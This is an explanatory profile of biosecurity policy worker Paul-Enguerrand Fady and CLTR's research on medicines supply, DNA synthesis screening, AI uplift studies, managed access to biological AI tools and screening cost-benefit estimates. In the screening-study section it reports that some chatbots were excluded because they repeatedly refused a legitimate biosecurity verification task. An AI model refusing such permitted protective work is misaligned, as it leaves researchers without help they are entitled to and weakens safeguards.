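# Paul-Enguerrand Fady on AI-enabled biological risk and UK biosecurity policy

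## Who is Paul-Enguerrand Fady, and what have they published?

Paul-Enguerrand Fady works on biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in Whitehall, London. Biosecurity means guarding against the deliberate or accidental release of harmful biological agents and preparing for outbreaks of any origin. Fady is the first-named author of CLTR's December 2025 cost-benefit analysis of DNA synthesis screening, which means checking orders for custom-made DNA, and the customers who place them, before shipping. They have co-written a journal paper on handing part of that checking to AI, given evidence to the House of Lords on the supply of medicines, and recorded a long podcast interview on AI and biological risk.

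Fady introduced themselves to the House of Lords in October 2025 as a biosecurity policy manager. Parliament's transcript gives them the title Dr. By August 2026 they were a Senior Biosecurity Policy Manager, according to the show notes for the Future of Life Institute interview *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity*. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

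### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), according to its undated staff list, *Our Team*. Sophie Rose, then CLTR's senior biosecurity policy adviser, described the organisation to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 30 April 2024, as part of the committee's *Engineering biology* (2024) inquiry. She said CLTR's purpose was to strengthen the UK government's ability to deal with extreme risks, and that it had one policy team each for biosecurity, artificial intelligence and risk management. Rose appeared alongside Piers Millett of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Fady was not a witness.

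Cassidy Nelson, who leads the biosecurity team, co-wrote both the cost-benefit analysis and the journal paper. Nelson worked as a public health doctor in Australia and co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*.

A think tank cannot make policy, so it depends on reaching the people who do, as CLTR's work on DNA screening illustrates. In October 2023 it ran a workshop for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on the obstacles to screening, which Nelson and Rose wrote up in *Report launch*. DSIT issued national screening guidance a year later. CLTR published its cost-benefit analysis in December 2025, and within weeks a parliamentarian asked the government for its view of the analysis. The minister Lord Vallance (2026), in *Genetics*,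 replied that CLTR sits on DSIT's advisory panel on responsible innovation in engineering biology, and that DSIT had invited it to present the analysis to the department and the panel in January 2026.

Such close access is a poor measure of influence, since the reply committed DSIT only to keep monitoring how its existing guidance was working. People also move between CLTR and government. Richard Moulange, a CLTR colleague who works on AI policy, went on secondment to the UK government in 2026, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin. CLTR has influence outside Britain too, as the European Commission appointed Nelson to its scientific panel under the EU AI Act, CLTR reported in *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter on global catastrophic biological risks.

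CLTR also sends written evidence to Parliament. In an earlier issue of the newsletter, *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*, edited by Tessa and Anemone (2025), CLTR reported submissions to two inquiries, one on the National Security Strategy and one on medicines security. It named Fady only as the person who would speak at the second inquiry, so the written submissions are best attributed to CLTR rather than to Fady. The same applies to CLTR's index of AI-enabled biological tools, a joint project with the research organisation RAND. Fady credited a colleague with leading another CLTR report, *Growing the UK Bioeconomy*.

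### Fady's evidence on medicines

Fady's oral evidence, published as an uncorrected transcript, is the fullest record of their arguments in their own words. They gave it on 15 October 2025 at the opening session of the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Medicines security* (2025) inquiry, alongside Keith Ridge, a former chief pharmaceutical officer for England, and Emilia Vann Yaroson, who lectures on supply chains at the University of Sheffield.

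Fady told the committee that "biological security is national security", arguing that a country that cannot obtain antibiotics in a crisis has a security problem, whatever caused the crisis. Hardly any of the session concerned AI or engineered pathogens. Fady used "medicines" and "medical countermeasures" (the vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment used against a biological threat) almost interchangeably. They said Britain buys too much from too few places, chiefly India and China. For 93 of the active ingredients used in medicines, there is no European manufacturer. Their best example was gentamicin, an antibiotic for meningitis and other infections. When NHS England checked its supply in about 2017, it found seven formulations from two manufacturers, both in the same Chinese city, a weakness that a count of suppliers would not have revealed.

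Fady would prefer Britain to divide drug production with its allies rather than bring all of it home. They said that drug companies moved manufacturing abroad from the 1990s to cut energy and labour costs, and that the British chemical industries that had supplied their factories then closed too, so subsidising drug makers alone would not bring production back. Every expert they had consulted thought complete reshoring was impossible, and Fady added that a country relying solely on its own factories would be as fragile as one with none. Austria has put €150 million into one class of antibiotics and France has put €7 million into a paracetamol plant, so Britain could buy those drugs from them and make something else.

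Their four recommendations began with that division of labour, which they wanted several departments to run jointly. They also asked for connected government databases, more openness with outside experts about stockpiles, and purchasing rules that reward reliable supply. To show why the data mattered, Fady said that no single person in government could list all the country's smallpox vaccine, with its locations and expiry dates. Fady described this as an anecdote they had checked with a number of people involved, and it should be treated as anecdotal evidence.

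Fady loosely compared the government's £520 million fund for life sciences manufacturing with a £400 billion cost for Covid-19, saying the second figure was a thousand times larger. It is about 770 times larger, and the ratio does not show how big the fund should be. Fady partly conceded this by ruling out £400 billion as "far too much". They were more guarded on clinical questions, and told the committee several times that they were not qualified to say what shortages meant for patients.

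The House of Lords Public Services Committee published its inquiry report, *Medicines security*, on 4 February 2026. According to the UK Parliament's summary for general readers, *Medicine security is a national priority*, the committee found little oversight or leadership of medicine stocks at the Department of Health and Social Care, and wanted public investment to build up British production of generic drugs and active ingredients. Fady and Ridge had both argued along these lines in the same session, so it is hard to credit either of them with the committee's conclusions.

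### How a DNA order is screened

Fady's written work deals mostly with a different supply chain, the one for synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA and RNA made to order. A laboratory that needs a particular gene can send the sequence to a commercial provider, which builds the DNA and posts it back. Vaccine developers, diagnostics firms and industrial biotechnology companies all depend on these products. The concern is that someone could use purchased DNA to build a dangerous pathogen without obtaining a live sample.

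*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026), which Fady co-wrote, describes how providers usually screen customers and orders before shipping. When a customer signs up, the provider checks the name against watchlists, confirms the institution and email address, and asks what the research is for. Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens. If it finds a "sequence of concern", a member of staff has to establish whether the customer has a legitimate need for it, by searching for publications and patents and, where necessary, asking for a grant award or a biosafety approval. Many customers have such a need, since vaccine research often requires pieces of the pathogen. The reviewer then ships the order, refuses it or asks for more information.

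This last stage is slow. Based on the figures in the cost-benefit analysis, customer checks on a flagged order cost more than a hundred times as much as the sequence checks. Providers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, have committed to both. Other providers don't have to, and according to Acelas and colleagues, no jurisdiction explicitly required providers to screen their customers in July 2026.

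Britain's approach so far is voluntary. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (8 October 2024) asks providers to record each customer's name and address, the person authorised to buy, the purpose of the work, and at least one further item, such as a publication history or the name of the institution's biosafety officer. Under the guidance, providers should ask customers to update this information at least every 18 months. They should also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), tell customers when an order contains a sequence of concern, and follow up. If the order still looks suspicious, they should report it to the Metropolitan Police.

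The guidance also covers companies that sell benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. DSIT wants these companies to sell only to users they have verified as legitimate, and to build screening into the machines. Users should be open about who they are and give notice when they transfer a synthesiser to someone else.

The document distinguishes legal duties from good practice. A laboratory that keeps certain dangerous nucleic acids must notify the Home Office under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, and some animal pathogens require a licence from the Health and Safety Executive. Those duties fall on the user. Under the guidance, which is voluntary, the provider should ask for proof that the user has met them. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares the guidance with an international standard, the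 industry consortium's protocol and American requirements, and finds that they share a main design of basic checks for everyone and closer checks for anyone ordering a sequence of concern.

### The screening research

In the cost-benefit analysis, Fady, Isaac Heron, Richard Bruns and Nelson assess whether Britain should make that voluntary system a legal requirement. They compare the expected harm a policy would prevent with what it would cost. The analysis comes with an interactive cost model and a separate volume by Fady, Nelson and colleagues (2025), *Annexes to “Cost-Benefit Analysis of Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening for the UK”*. The Public Health Agency of Canada lists a webinar on the analysis for 9 March 2026 but doesn't name a speaker.

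The journal paper is about a narrower problem, the expense of the customer checks. Fady is fourth of its five authors. The team took 41 researchers with a public record, paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern, and had five large language models do the background research. The models had to check whether the customer was at the institution they claimed, whether it was a genuine life sciences organisation, whether the email domain belonged to it, and whether the customer or institution appeared on a sanctions list. They also had to find earlier work that would explain the order. The team ran each model once with web search alone and once with specialist databases added.

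The best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the databases, was correct on 90.2% of the checks, compared with 89.0% for human screeners. It cost $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04. About $1.08 of that paid for a person to review the model's report, leaving about $0.10 for the research itself. Acelas and colleagues want to keep the human review and say that people should continue to decide whether an order ships.

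The comparison has limits. The human screeners were two of the paper's authors, who knew the field but did not screen customers for a living. With only 41 profiles, the test could not reliably detect a difference in accuracy smaller than about ten percentage points. Everyone in the sample had left a public trail, which many students and technicians have not. The authors' listed affiliations include Aclid, a company that sells screening software. Deliberate deception is probably the most serious problem. In a small side test with a fabricated customer, all ten set-ups noticed most of the warning signs, yet eight accepted a false identity. The models all date from before November 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the paper offers no evidence on this.

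The team left out several well-known models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they frequently refused the task on biosecurity grounds, even though the task was itself a safeguard.

### Two kinds of AI tool

Acelas and colleagues suggest that the same checks could decide who gets to use AI models with advanced biological abilities, which policy specialists call managed access. Fady discusses this in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, along with screening, stockpiles and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). In biosecurity, "AI" refers to two different things.

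General chatbots run on large language models trained on text of every sort, and can explain a paper or suggest why an experiment failed. AI-enabled biological tools are models trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins and genomes. *ADAPT* (Palya and Nelson, 2026), a paper by two of Fady's co-authors, says that language models spread existing biological knowledge to more people, while the specialised models extend what anyone can design. The biological tools have advanced quickly. In April 2025 the US National Academies judged that they could not design a self-replicating virus from scratch. That September, researchers published the first working genomes written entirely by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria.

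Rose had drawn a similar line for the Lords in 2024. They said a biological tool supplies one piece of useful information, and an attacker would still have to carry out every other step. A chatbot might matter more at the laboratory bench, where beginners get stuck and usually ask a senior colleague. In either case, the risk depends on uplift, the extra ability AI gives someone beyond what they could manage with other available resources. Rose cited studies by RAND and OpenAI that had found little uplift in planning an attack, but those studies tested the chatbots of early 2024. The line between the two kinds of tool has also blurred since then. Palya and Nelson report that developers increasingly combine them in systems that both converse and design.

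## How does Fady think AI changes biological risk, and how should models be governed?

Fady's broadest public discussion of AI is an interview that the Future of Life Institute published on 7 August 2026. The interview covers how new tools could help defenders develop vaccines and diagnostics but also make misuse easier. It also covers three ways to reduce the risk: managed access to models, know-your-customer checks on the people who use them, and DNA synthesis screening. The show notes outline this argument but don't give Fady's reasons for each step. Other specialists, including colleagues at CLTR, have made a similar case at length, though Fady may not share all their views.

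### Attackers and defenders

AI has already helped defend against disease. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, to predict which mutations would help the virus escape immunity. The models also sped up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). A newer family of models has designed antimicrobial peptides, small molecules that attack microbes, and 97% of the peptides showed activity in experiments. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also sees a use for AI in spotting unusual disease patterns across human, animal and plant health records, which American agencies hold in separate systems.

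Much of this ability is useful to both defenders and attackers. A model that predicts how a virus might escape immunity can help a vaccine designer prepare for new variants, but it could also help an attacker look for them. Who benefits from better predictions depends a lot on how quickly each side can turn them into something that works outside a computer.

Several specialists think attackers have the advantage here. Scharfman and Strahle, in *Biosecurity Strategy* (2026), argue that AI design tools may improve at the pace of computing, while the physical infrastructure of defence will not. *Securing the Interface*, an essay on the Substack of Fady's CLTR colleague Richard Moulange, draws on a RAND paper that identified five asymmetries between attack and defence in biology, four of which favour the attacker. One of these four is time, because a pathogen can spread while defenders are still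 testing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine. Fady's evidence to the Lords on medicines is relevant to the same problem, since designing an antibiotic faster is of limited use to a country that can't obtain the ingredients.

But attackers face physical obstacles too. Someone with a design still has to make the pathogen, keep it viable and release it, and most people have never worked in a laboratory. The attacker's advantage grows if AI can replace much of the practical skill this takes. Otherwise, defenders may have years to build the factories and surveillance systems they lack.

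People who take the danger seriously still disagree about its size. In a podcast interview with Wiblin, recorded in January 2026, Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic that year at 1–2% and expected that chance to rise, though this was a personal estimate and not a CLTR position. Moulange also rejects the idea that nature already produces the worst pathogens, telling 80,000 Hours that engineers routinely improve on nature and could do so with pathogens. Jason Kaelber, a virologist at Rutgers University, is less alarmed. In the podcast episode *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026), Kaelber says the danger is real but does not expect it to end civilisation, and thinks much of the safety debate focuses on the wrong targets.

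### Has AI lowered the barriers?

Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers to misuse the most immediate misuse risk from AI in biology. Researchers can test whether AI lowers these barriers by giving some participants a language model and others only the internet, then comparing their results on the same task. The studies from early 2024 that Rose cited to the Lords found little uplift in planning an attack. Later studies have found much more uplift in computer-based work, but very little conclusive evidence of uplift in laboratory work.

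*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, reports the largest gains. Novices attempted eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. But they did worse than the models working alone, which suggests that the novices sometimes made the models' results worse.

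People with more training also benefit. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, run for the system card (the safety report) of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those without it. The difference was statistically significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Anthropic was testing its own product, though a finding that the product makes dangerous work easier is bad publicity for the company.

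The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that modelled parts of a virology workflow. Access to language models did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, though it produced modest gains in intermediate progress. The estimated improvement across the tasks was 1.42-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, where 1 means no effect. The models may therefore have made the novices slightly worse or more than twice as good. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in which ten novices tried to get bacteria to produce a protein, and it was also inconclusive.

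Sceptics can build a strong case on these results. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. A chatbot can describe a procedure, but a beginner may not notice that a step has gone wrong, ask a useful question about it or recognise a bad answer. Chan and colleagues warn that models can pass some biology benchmarks using simple statistical shortcuts, and that accuracy on written tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. They also note that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental validation.

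Brent and McKelvey, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), reply that people overrate tacit knowledge. They argue that the models of 2025 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon, citing examples of accurate guidance on recreating a known virus. These examples are good evidence about the quality of the instructions, but the sceptics doubt that a beginner could carry them out, an ability that Hong and colleagues measured.

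A better reply to the sceptics is that the trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones are now available. It also tested novices, who may be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment. A 2026 survey of the research found no laboratory trial that had measured uplift among experienced people, who would probably reach a dangerous level first.

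Automation could also make practical skill less of an obstacle. Chan and colleagues describe three validation experiments in which a laboratory robot, directed by scripts that an OpenAI model wrote, assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Assembling DNA falls far short of making a pathogen, but the robot did physical work that a person would otherwise have done by hand.

AI has clearly lowered the barriers to planning and analysis. The trials of laboratory work neither establish a large effect nor rule one out, and they have not tested the people who matter most.

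### Which biological tools cause most concern?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbots. For AI-enabled biological tools, the broadest survey is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and CLTR produced in 2025. Zakaria, in *Global Risk Index* (2026), a presentation for RAND Europe, explains how the team went about it. They divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen properties. A search found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, which they cut to 57 of the most advanced. (Chan and colleagues give a total of 1,107 for what appears to be the same analysis.)

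The team then assessed which capabilities of the 57 tools someone could misuse, how mature and available each tool was, and where it fitted in the chain of steps leading to harm. They combined these assessments into a single score and sorted the tools into three groups.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
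| Remainder | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Several of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The 23% figure applies to a shortlist of advanced tools, not to all 1,131. A red rating is a reason to examine a tool more closely, but it does not show that anyone could cause harm with it.

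Eight of the 13 red tools (about 62%) were fully open source, so anyone could download and run them. Chan and colleagues report no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, so developers did not appear to be holding back the riskier tools. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research, so any fixed list will soon be out of date. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static, and is building an observatory to track new tools continuously. It will provide summaries to the public and detailed assessments to trusted government users. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools.

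### How managed access works

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), written for the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello propose a tiered version of managed access. NTI lists the framework's three elements as risk levels, tiered access and ways to verify that a user is legitimate.

A developer would first judge how much harm a tool could do. It could release a low-risk tool to everyone and a more dangerous one only to approved researchers, or it could keep the model on its own servers and let users send requests to it. It might also restrict only certain functions. Yassif describes growing support for restricting access to data in the same way, so that sensitive information about human pathogens would not be freely available for training new models.

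Someone who wanted the restricted version would then apply for it and go through know-your-customer checks. The term comes from banking, where firms must establish who their clients are. The checks could be much like those that Acelas and colleagues tested for DNA orders.

After approving a user, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still log requests, look for unusual patterns, limit how much anyone uses it and withdraw access. Carter and Butchello see this oversight as a major benefit of managed access, alongside keeping malicious users out.

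Checking the user matters more for biological tools than for chatbots. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request in plain English. A protein model works with sequences and structures, has no information about why someone wants them, and cannot refuse in the same way. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filters on the model's output will also miss novel threats, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. It proposes a three-tier system of customer checks modelled on anti-money-laundering rules.

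None of this works once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and needs to run. Anyone can then copy the model onto their own computer without applying for an account, and the developer can't see their requests or withdraw their access. They can also train the model further to undo its safeguards. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability with additional training. The developers of the eight open red tools could restrict future versions, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

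Managed access has weaknesses even when the weights stay private. An insider with a real job at a real institution would pass the checks. A good impostor might too, since most of the AI set-ups that Acelas and colleagues tried accepted a false identity. A well-resourced state might build its own model, since many biological tools need only modest computing power. Moulange told Wiblin that access controls are useful but not enough on their own. This is also the best argument for combining them with DNA screening, since a person with an unrestricted model still needs physical DNA.

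The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) plans managed access for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI platform for responding to new outbreaks. CEPI is working with RAND to identify how someone might misuse the platform. This work builds on earlier research by RAND and CLTR.

### Testing models before release

A developer needs to know what its model can do to choose a sensible access tier. Testing is most useful before release, because publishing the weights is irreversible. Chan and colleagues recommend testing whether a biological model can generate hazardous sequences, predict how virulent a pathogen would be, or produce designs that DNA screening would miss. They would repeat the tests after trying to retrain the model for harmful purposes. They also recommend testing the whole system when a developer connects a model to databases, software or laboratory equipment,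 since those connections can add abilities that the model lacks by itself.

Judging by the Future of Life Institute's chapter times, Fady and the interviewer spent about six and a half minutes on model release and evaluations, and about 27 minutes on DNA screening, including incentives, liability and mandates. The show notes don't include Fady's position on whether developers should publish model weights or who should run the evaluations.

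The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) as a body has said more, although its main advice on biological tools dates from 2024. It told the UK government then that the risks, and the options for reducing them, were "not yet sufficiently well understood" to support well-designed regulation. It recommended further work to understand both, along with guidelines that developers would at first follow voluntarily. An earlier CLTR report by Nelson and Rose had warned that people could exaggerate or overlook the threat without a calibrated understanding of it. The risk index has since identified the tools that most need attention, but it has not shown which safeguards would work on them. The case for waiting to regulate is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but it has not disappeared.

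Britain's AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, tests advanced models from leading developers for dangerous abilities, including help with biological and chemical weapons. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models had become better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems, and that models with tools such as web search could increasingly produce feasible laboratory protocols. The institute depends on developers' cooperation, and Britain has no dedicated AI law that would let it block a release. The United States had a similar gap in July 2026, when the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reported that no federal framework required developers to assess biological risk before releasing a model.

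Britain does not appear to be close to passing an AI law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Fady's interview came out almost four months before Burnham's announcement, so it does not show what they think of the plan.

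The 57 biological tools on the index came from 24 countries, so Britain could not regulate most of their developers alone, and an international agreement would help in this respect. But Zakaria points out that existing AI rules mainly concern large language models and controls on powerful computing hardware may miss biological tools altogether. An agreement that covered only the largest AI companies would have the same problem.

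## Is mandatory DNA synthesis screening worth its cost to the UK?

Fady, Heron, Bruns and Nelson concluded that mandatory screening is worth its cost to the UK. In a December 2025 analysis for CLTR, they estimated that it would return about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, according to Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) in *Competitive Compliance*. Hovde and Weathers work for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Franz is a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute. They use the British figure to argue for an American mandate, which they expect would give broadly similar results.

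The figure applies to a legal requirement to screen every order longer than 50 base pairs (the paired letters of a DNA molecule). DSIT already asks for screening at almost exactly that length in its voluntary guidance, so the main change would be that providers could no longer opt out. The benefit would be a lower chance of pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents. Providers and laboratories would pay for screening every year, but it would prevent such an incident only rarely.

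Much of that benefit depends on other countries. The UK's net gain rises sixfold if screening improves worldwide, according to RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which cites the CLTR study. Pathogens cross borders, and a British law can cover only some of the orders that could endanger people in Britain.

### A worked example

The expected annual benefit of mandatory screening is the annual probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the share of that risk the policy would remove. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from CLTR. If a human-caused pandemic had a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost Britain £350 billion, the expected loss would be £3.5 billion a year. If mandatory screening removed 2% of that risk, it would be worth £70 million a year. If it cost £20 million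 a year, the benefit would be 3.5 times the cost.

At that ratio, the benefit could fall by about 71% before the costs exceeded it. For example, if the other inputs were right, the policy would break even with an annual probability of 0.29% instead of 1%. This margin is less comfortable than it looks because the three inputs are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If the true probability, loss and share were each two-thirds of the estimate, the benefit would fall to about £21 million and the policy would barely pay for itself. If each were 50% higher than the estimate, the benefit would be about £236 million.

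### How the model works

RAND Europe adapted CLTR's model for its EU study, so the EU version is a good guide to how this kind of estimate works. The numbers below are for the EU, and CLTR's inputs for Britain may differ. The team looked ten years ahead and discounted future costs and benefits at 4% a year, which makes €100 next year worth about €96 today. The model has more than 200 uncertain inputs. The team ran it 1,000 times, drawing new values for the inputs each time, and reported the average result with a range around it.

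A mandate would cost the EU an average of €660 million a year. Less than €20 million of this would go to public administration and enforcement. Providers would spend about €270 million on screening, and researchers about €69 million on compliance. The largest cost, €310 million, comes from legitimate research that screening delays, prevents or drives abroad. RAND Europe expects researchers to place 0.6% fewer orders in the EU, and values each lost order at about €1,000.

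To estimate the benefits, the team considered four kinds of event: pandemics on the scale of Covid-19, smaller global outbreaks such as mpox, major disruption to farming, and local attacks or accidents. Large pandemics account for most of the benefit. The team gave them a 1% annual probability in 2027 and put the harm to the EU at €12 trillion to €28 trillion, including the monetary value of lost health. They then estimated how much of the risk comes from DNA ordered in the EU, and how much of that risk a mandate would remove.

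These last two steps greatly reduce the estimated benefit. A 1% chance of losing €20 trillion is an expected loss of €200 billion a year, but the estimated benefit of a mandate in 2027 is €2.9 billion, or roughly 1.5% of that. The case for screening therefore depends on pandemics being so costly that even a small reduction in their probability is worth more than the cost of screening.

In the model, accidents and attacks each account for about half of the risk. Laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens account for about half of the accident risk, and screening would stop almost none of their accidents because they would pass the checks. Most of the reduction in accident risk would come from keeping hazardous material away from unsuitable laboratories and people who order it by mistake.

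RAND Europe distinguishes between naive attackers, who don't know about screening and order from any company, and strategic ones, who look for a way around it. A strategic attacker makes a limited number of attempts and gives up if they all fail. RAND Europe estimates that a mandate would stop 35% of attacks (range 23% to 49%). Most of the rest would succeed by using foreign suppliers.

AI affects the calculation mainly through the probability of a pandemic. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the annual chance of an event about as harmful as Covid-19 at 1.5%, given the AI capabilities of the time. RAND Europe lowered this to 1% for 2027 and assumed it would rise as the DNA market grows, but did not add a separate increase for progress in AI. If newer models have made attacks easier since the survey, the estimated benefits of screening are too low. But the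 laboratory trials of AI uplift are inconclusive, so the experts relied heavily on judgement.

### Three options for the EU

RAND Europe used the model to compare voluntary guidance, a screening condition attached to EU research funding, and a legal mandate like the one the European Commission proposed in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. In the table, costs and benefits are annual averages over the ten years.

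| Option | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38m | €180m | €140m | 1% |
| Condition on EU funding | €140m | €920m | €780m | 6% |
| Legal mandate | €660m | €4.1bn | €3.5bn | 35% |

RAND Europe's summary gives larger net benefits than the table (€193 million, €1.1 billion and €4.6 billion a year) because it uses the model's values for 2036, when the DNA market will be bigger. The table's averages are a better guide to the whole period. The ranges are very wide. For a mandate, the average net benefit runs from a loss of €400 million a year to a gain of €14 billion a year.

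All three options return roughly €5 to €7 for each euro spent. The funding condition returns slightly more per euro than the mandate, but going from the condition to a mandate would cost another €520 million a year and bring about €3.2 billion in extra benefits, which is still about €6 for every extra euro.

The mandate stops so many more attacks because when only some suppliers screen, an attacker refused by one can try another. Suppose an attacker approaches five suppliers at random, and every supplier that screens refuses the order. If half of all suppliers screen, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%. It rises to 33% if 80% screen, and to 77% if 95% do. The last few suppliers to start screening therefore make a large difference.

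The EU study is weak confirmation of the British one. It builds on CLTR's model, Bruns worked on both studies, and CLTR and RAND Europe had already collaborated on the risk index for biological tools. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, commissioned the EU study. The results may still be right, but if CLTR's model has a structural fault, the EU version probably has it too. A similar answer from a separate team that built its own model would be much better evidence.

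### Why don't all companies screen already?

A company that screens carefully has to pay for staff and may deliver orders later, while the benefit goes to society as a whole. A customer in a hurry can go to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Companies therefore have a reason to screen too little, even if they would all prefer that everyone screened. Most of the providers RAND Europe interviewed favoured a mandate for this reason, though it interviewed only three.

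Unclear rules also add to the cost of screening. Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA providers and the scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said the biggest cost was not knowing what counts as adequate screening. Providers couldn't tell whether they were spending more on it than their competitors, and scientists didn't know which orders would be flagged or what paperwork they would need to get them cleared. A mandate with a clear standard would help both groups. It would also give companies that develop screening software a more certain market, which could lower prices.

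Legal liability would also add costs. Providers currently reject fewer than 0.001% of orders, and face no legal penalty for shipping one that falls short of a voluntary standard. RAND Europe expects them to become more cautious under any new policy and to reject legitimate customers in 0.01% to 0.11% of the orders they screen, at least ten times the current rejection rate. A mandate would also require legal reviews, monitoring and extra management. Using Canadian research on regulation, RAND Europe estimated that these indirect costs would be one to three times as large as the direct ones.

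Hovde and colleagues propose that the US government securely share its list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens, so that screeners could clear researchers there without repeating the checks. This would save legitimate users time but offer no protection against an insider at a registered institution.

### Are the risk estimates just guesswork?

They largely are, because there is no long record of human-caused pandemics from which to calculate an annual probability, and the modellers have to rely on expert forecasts. Running the model 1,000 times shows what follows if the true values lie within the ranges they chose, but it doesn't test whether those ranges are right.

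The usual reply to doubts about the forecasts is to ask how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. RAND Europe calculated that an EU mandate would have no net benefit in 2036 if the annual probability of a major pandemic were below 0.06% instead of 1%, if the expected harm from the events that screening prevents were below €1 trillion, or if the compliance rate were under 20%.

The first two thresholds look too generous. Estimated benefits in 2036 are about 5.6 times the costs, and in the study's sensitivity test, benefits change almost in proportion to the probability of a pandemic. The policy should therefore stop paying for itself at an annual probability of around 0.15%, or one major human-caused pandemic about every 700 years. For the true probability to be that low, the experts would still have to be overestimating the danger about sixfold.

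Britain has less room for error. At a benefit-cost ratio of 3.5, an overestimate of three and a half times would wipe out the net benefit, and an error that large is quite possible in a forecast based on so little history. The forecast could also be too low, and better data might not arrive until after another pandemic. The estimate supports a mandate, but the £3.50 return is only approximate.

The cost estimates are easier to check, and they may be too high. RAND Europe assumed that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs €100, but noted that some companies now quote $20. Acelas, Fady and colleagues tested AI-assisted checks that were far cheaper still, though only on simulated orders. Such savings would noticeably reduce the total cost.

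### Would a mandate hurt small firms?

For researchers, the extra cost would be small. An EU mandate's private costs would be about 20% of the value of the synthetic DNA and RNA market, but these products usually take up less than 1% of a research budget. If providers passed on the whole cost, research would become at most 0.2% more expensive.

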